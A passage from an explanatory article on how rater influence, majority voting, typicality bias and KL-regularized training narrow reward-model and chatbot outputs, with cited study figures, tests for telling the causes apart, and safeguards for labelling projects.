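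Reward model training usually counts five votes for A as five separate pieces of evidence, even if four are copies. When all raters prefer the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula fits their votes better the further apart the two responses' scores are, without limit. Other pairs in the data, and safeguards such as early stopping, keep the scores from moving too far apart. Copying makes more pairs unanimous, so it pushes scores apart more often.

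Genuine agreement between raters is fairly low, which gives developers a baseline. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.27 in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 0.39 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. If kappa rose sharply after a project began showing tallies, the raters might have learned the guidelines better, or they might just have copied each other. Developers could find out which only by collecting new labels from raters who can't see the tallies.

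### Narrow outputs without any copying

Chatbots often give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Raters following each other could produce this, but so could at least three other causes.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people share a preference for text that sounds typical, which they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, another NVIDIA dataset, in which raters had scored both responses as equally correct. They used two base models (models trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to be assistants) to measure how predictable each response was. When one response was one standard deviation more predictable than the other, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high.

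That would turn an even split into about 59 to 41, close to the 60% in the worked example. With β = 0.25 and equal starting probabilities, training would raise the more typical answer to about 80%. *Verbalized Sampling* expresses the effect as an exponent, 1 + α/β, that sharpens the starting model's probabilities, where α is the strength of the bias. It estimates α at 0.57 and 0.65 using average predictability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would therefore greatly exaggerate the sharpening for long responses.

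The evidence that raters favour predictable text is fairly strong, but some of that preference may be justified. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more predictable. Base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52 to 62% of pairs across four datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. So the pattern can arise without human raters or a visible tally of earlier choices.

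Majority voting hides disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, not simple mistakes. They also tested a strong existing reward model from Skywork. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the model still gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of being preferred, on average, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed.

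Majority voting can have as large an effect as showing raters a tally. If 60% of raters prefer A on each of many similar pairs, the majority of five independent raters will favour A on 68% of them. A reward model trained only on these majorities will learn a score difference of 0.77, and training with β = 0.25 will then raise the probability of A to about 96%. This is nearly the same result as in the example with influenced labels, even though no rater saw another's choice.

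Copying can reduce this effect. If every later rater copies the first, the majority favours A on only 60% of pairs, and the score difference falls back to 0.41. The reward model then favours A less strongly, but each majority verdict is less reliable.

Developers can preserve the disagreement between raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes soft labels, which record that 60% of raters preferred A instead of naming A the winner. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a small group of reward models matched vote shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, which made the models better at recognising divisive pairs. But all these methods preserve the vote share they are given, even if showing raters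 a tally of earlier votes has raised it from 60% to 69%.

Training with the penalty formula concentrates outputs even if the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of raters prefer A, training with no penalty would make the chatbot give A every time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) add in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers have equal scores, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the starting model. A good answer that was rare at the start therefore stays rare compared with an equally good common one, however small β is.

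In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from the meaning of the votes. They trained Qwen and Llama models on human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, weighting the answers either equally or by how well they had done in the voting. At the strongest weighting, an answer one standard deviation above the average for its question had about seven times the weight of an answer one standard deviation below. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the models gave to human answers they hadn't seen.

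The researchers then randomly shuffled the same weights among the answers to each question. The models lost at least as much of their fit to human answers, but no longer got better at predicting which answers people preferred. A model's fit to the range of human answers can therefore worsen whether the votes reflect quality, copying or chance.

Much of the narrowing can also happen before a developer uses any preference labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training. It studied three versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, on 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

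| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while learning from example answers written by two other AI models. Some of the loss was an improvement, because the trained models gave fewer different wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one coding task, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

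*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found very similar outputs after the first stage of fine-tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which tracked a model called Zephyr through its training stages, attributes more of the loss of variety to preference training. The model gave ten answers to each of 200 questions, and the researchers grouped similar answers. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 8.6 after training on examples and to 8.0 after preference training, so the two stages contributed about equally. The evidence for attributing more to preference training is that the share of questions where all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.5% to 4%, or from three questions to eight. Zephyr's preference labels came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings were produced by an AI model, so no human rater could have copied another.

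Training also does not always make a model too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared how often two answers from the same model matched and how often two people's answers did. For programming problems, it measured similarity instead of exact matches, and found that some models' answers were less varied than people's and others' were more varied. Fine-tuning on enough human examples moved both groups towards the human level.

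### How to tell the causes apart

A finished chatbot's narrow outputs can't show which cause was at work. The causes leave different traces earlier in the process:

| Cause | Remains when raters can't see earlier choices? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shown choices | No | Show different tallies for the same pair to randomly chosen raters |
| Liking for familiar text | Yes | Check whether independent raters favour the more predictable of two equally good answers |
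| Majority voting | Yes | Retrain the reward model on every individual vote |
| Training step | Yes | Keep the reward model and change β, or shuffle the weights |

To trace a tally's effect through training, a developer could show it to a random half of the raters and have both halves judge the same pairs. The developer would then train one reward model on each half's labels, with equal numbers of labels, and use each to train a chatbot with the same β and starting model. The other causes would affect both chatbots, so a consistent difference between them would come from the tally. Training on individual votes and then on majorities would show how much the pooling rule adds.

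Distinguishing 69% support from 60% would take about 420 labels in each group if all the labels were independent. The group that sees tallies would need more, preferably spread over many pairs and several worlds.

The causes can also reinforce each other. If familiar wording turns an even pair into a 59–41 split, a tally with λ = 0.5 would widen it to about 67–33. In the experiment, the extra eight points would correctly count as the tally's effect, but the tally would have had no effect without the raters' initial preference.

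### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to hide earlier choices until a rater has voted, as model arenas do. Revealing the result after every vote still carries some risk, because a rater who keeps seeing that longer answers won may start choosing them on later pairs. A project could reveal results only at the end of each batch, but raters who have misunderstood the task would then take longer to find out.

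If a project wants discussion, it can collect everyone's independent label first and let raters revise afterward. It should save both versions, since the revised labels can't show how much raters originally disagreed. The second round takes time, so a budget of 10,000 verdicts with five raters per pair covers 1,000 pairs instead of 2,000. If preferences diverge on 39% of pairs, as in MultiPref, and the project holds a second round only for those, it can cover about 1,440.

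Randomising which answer appears on the left takes almost no effort and stops a preference for one side from consistently helping one answer. Randomising the order in which raters judge a pair also helps, because otherwise the first shift of workers might cast the first votes on every pair. Someone still has to vote first, so later raters can copy earlier choices, but the early lead is less likely to reflect one particular group.

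Parallel groups limit how far an early mistake can spread. If raters give the tally half the weight (w = 0.5), a single sequence of 100 labels is worth about 19 independent ones. Splitting the same raters into ten groups, each with its own tally, raises this to about 34, and 20 groups of five raise it to about 44. This requires no extra labels, but the project has to keep the groups separate. Comparing groups can also reveal that results are unpredictable, but the groups may all agree on an inflated share, so the project still needs some raters who see no tally.

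Any project that shows earlier choices should record what each rater saw, including the tally at that moment, the position of each answer, and any suggested label, and whether the rater had discussed the pair. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar records for checking whether preferences are genuine: repeated items in different sessions, equivalent items with different wording, random order, and data on each annotator. Repeated items help separate the tally's effect from the changes raters would make without it. If 15% of choices flip on a second viewing without a tally and 20% flip with one, the tally accounts for only about five points. Such records also make workers easier to track, so a project has to protect the records.

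It also matters when a tally starts. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a labelling company delivers data over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. If the tally started in the first week, later raters would see the least reliable votes in the project. The project could reset the tally once calibration ends.

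Developers can also try to remove the influence afterwards. If raters follow the multiplicative curve, and s is the share shown for answer A, the Bradley–Terry score difference becomes

r_A − r_B + λ ln(s / (1 − s))

In the worked example, this is 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.81, which gives the observed 0.81. The developer would fit the scores and λ together, then drop the second term when scoring new answers. The logarithm is undefined when one answer has no votes, so the developer could add one imaginary vote to each side.

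This correction, like those Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated, depends on a good estimate of the influence, here λ. If λ is 0.5 and the developer assumes 0.3, the corrected difference is 0.57 instead of 0.41, so 40% of the distortion remains. Good answers also tend to have high tallies, which makes their quality hard to separate from the tally's influence unless the project showed some tallies at random. In the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, Ho and Yin warn that methods for combining labels often assume the labels are independent, and that measures meant to improve annotators' judgment may violate this assumption.

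Once a project has identified a likely bias, Draws and colleagues suggest measuring its influence, trying to reduce it, and documenting it for people who use the data later. Documentation is especially valuable for preference datasets because other developers reuse them. Developers who read that raters saw a tally would know not to treat five matching votes as five independent opinions.

### Pairwise voting in wiki surveys

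Salganik later worked on a voting system that avoids some of MusicLab's problems. In *Wiki Surveys* (2015), Salganik and Levy describe a website that asks a question and shows visitors two answers at a time. Visitors choose one, say they can't decide, or add their own answer, which can then appear in other visitors' pairs. New York City used the system to collect and rank ideas for its sustainability plan.

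The software chooses the pairs, so a popular idea doesn't get more attention just by being at the top of a list. An idea's score estimates how often it would beat a randomly chosen rival, so an idea added late still has a fair chance even with few comparisons, as in a model arena.

A labelling project could use this design to compare many answers to one prompt, including answers that raters write themselves. It could also let raters propose and vote on rules for the guidelines. The main drawback is that most pairs would get few votes, since forty answers make 780 possible pairs. The ranking would therefore depend on a statistical model to compare answers that raters never saw together. The project would also have to hide the ranking until voting ended, or raters could look up the favourites before choosing.

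### When raters should compare notes

Independence between raters is less valuable when the guidelines determine the right answer, as with a rule that a chatbot must never state a drug dose without mentioning the patient's weight. If one rater overlooks this rule and another points it out, their agreement doesn't distort the data.

Discussion can settle only some disagreements this way. In samples that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined by hand, factual or other errors played a part in 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38% and 44%, respectively. Unless the company has a rule about length, there is nothing to correct when one rater likes a short answer and another wants more detail.

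Raters can learn the rules without seeing votes on the pairs they are about to label. The designers could prepare practice pairs with answers and reasons, let raters discuss them, and then collect independent labels on new pairs. A few hidden test pairs with known answers would show whether raters learned the rules. This approach also passes on the designers' mistakes, so raters need a way to challenge an answer they think is wrong.

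Du, also in the workshop proceedings, points out that annotators keep learning from discussion and from deciding disputed cases, which changes their later labels. On matters of taste, a persuasive colleague could therefore influence a rater for the rest of the project, so it would be safer to delay discussion until the independent labels have been collected.
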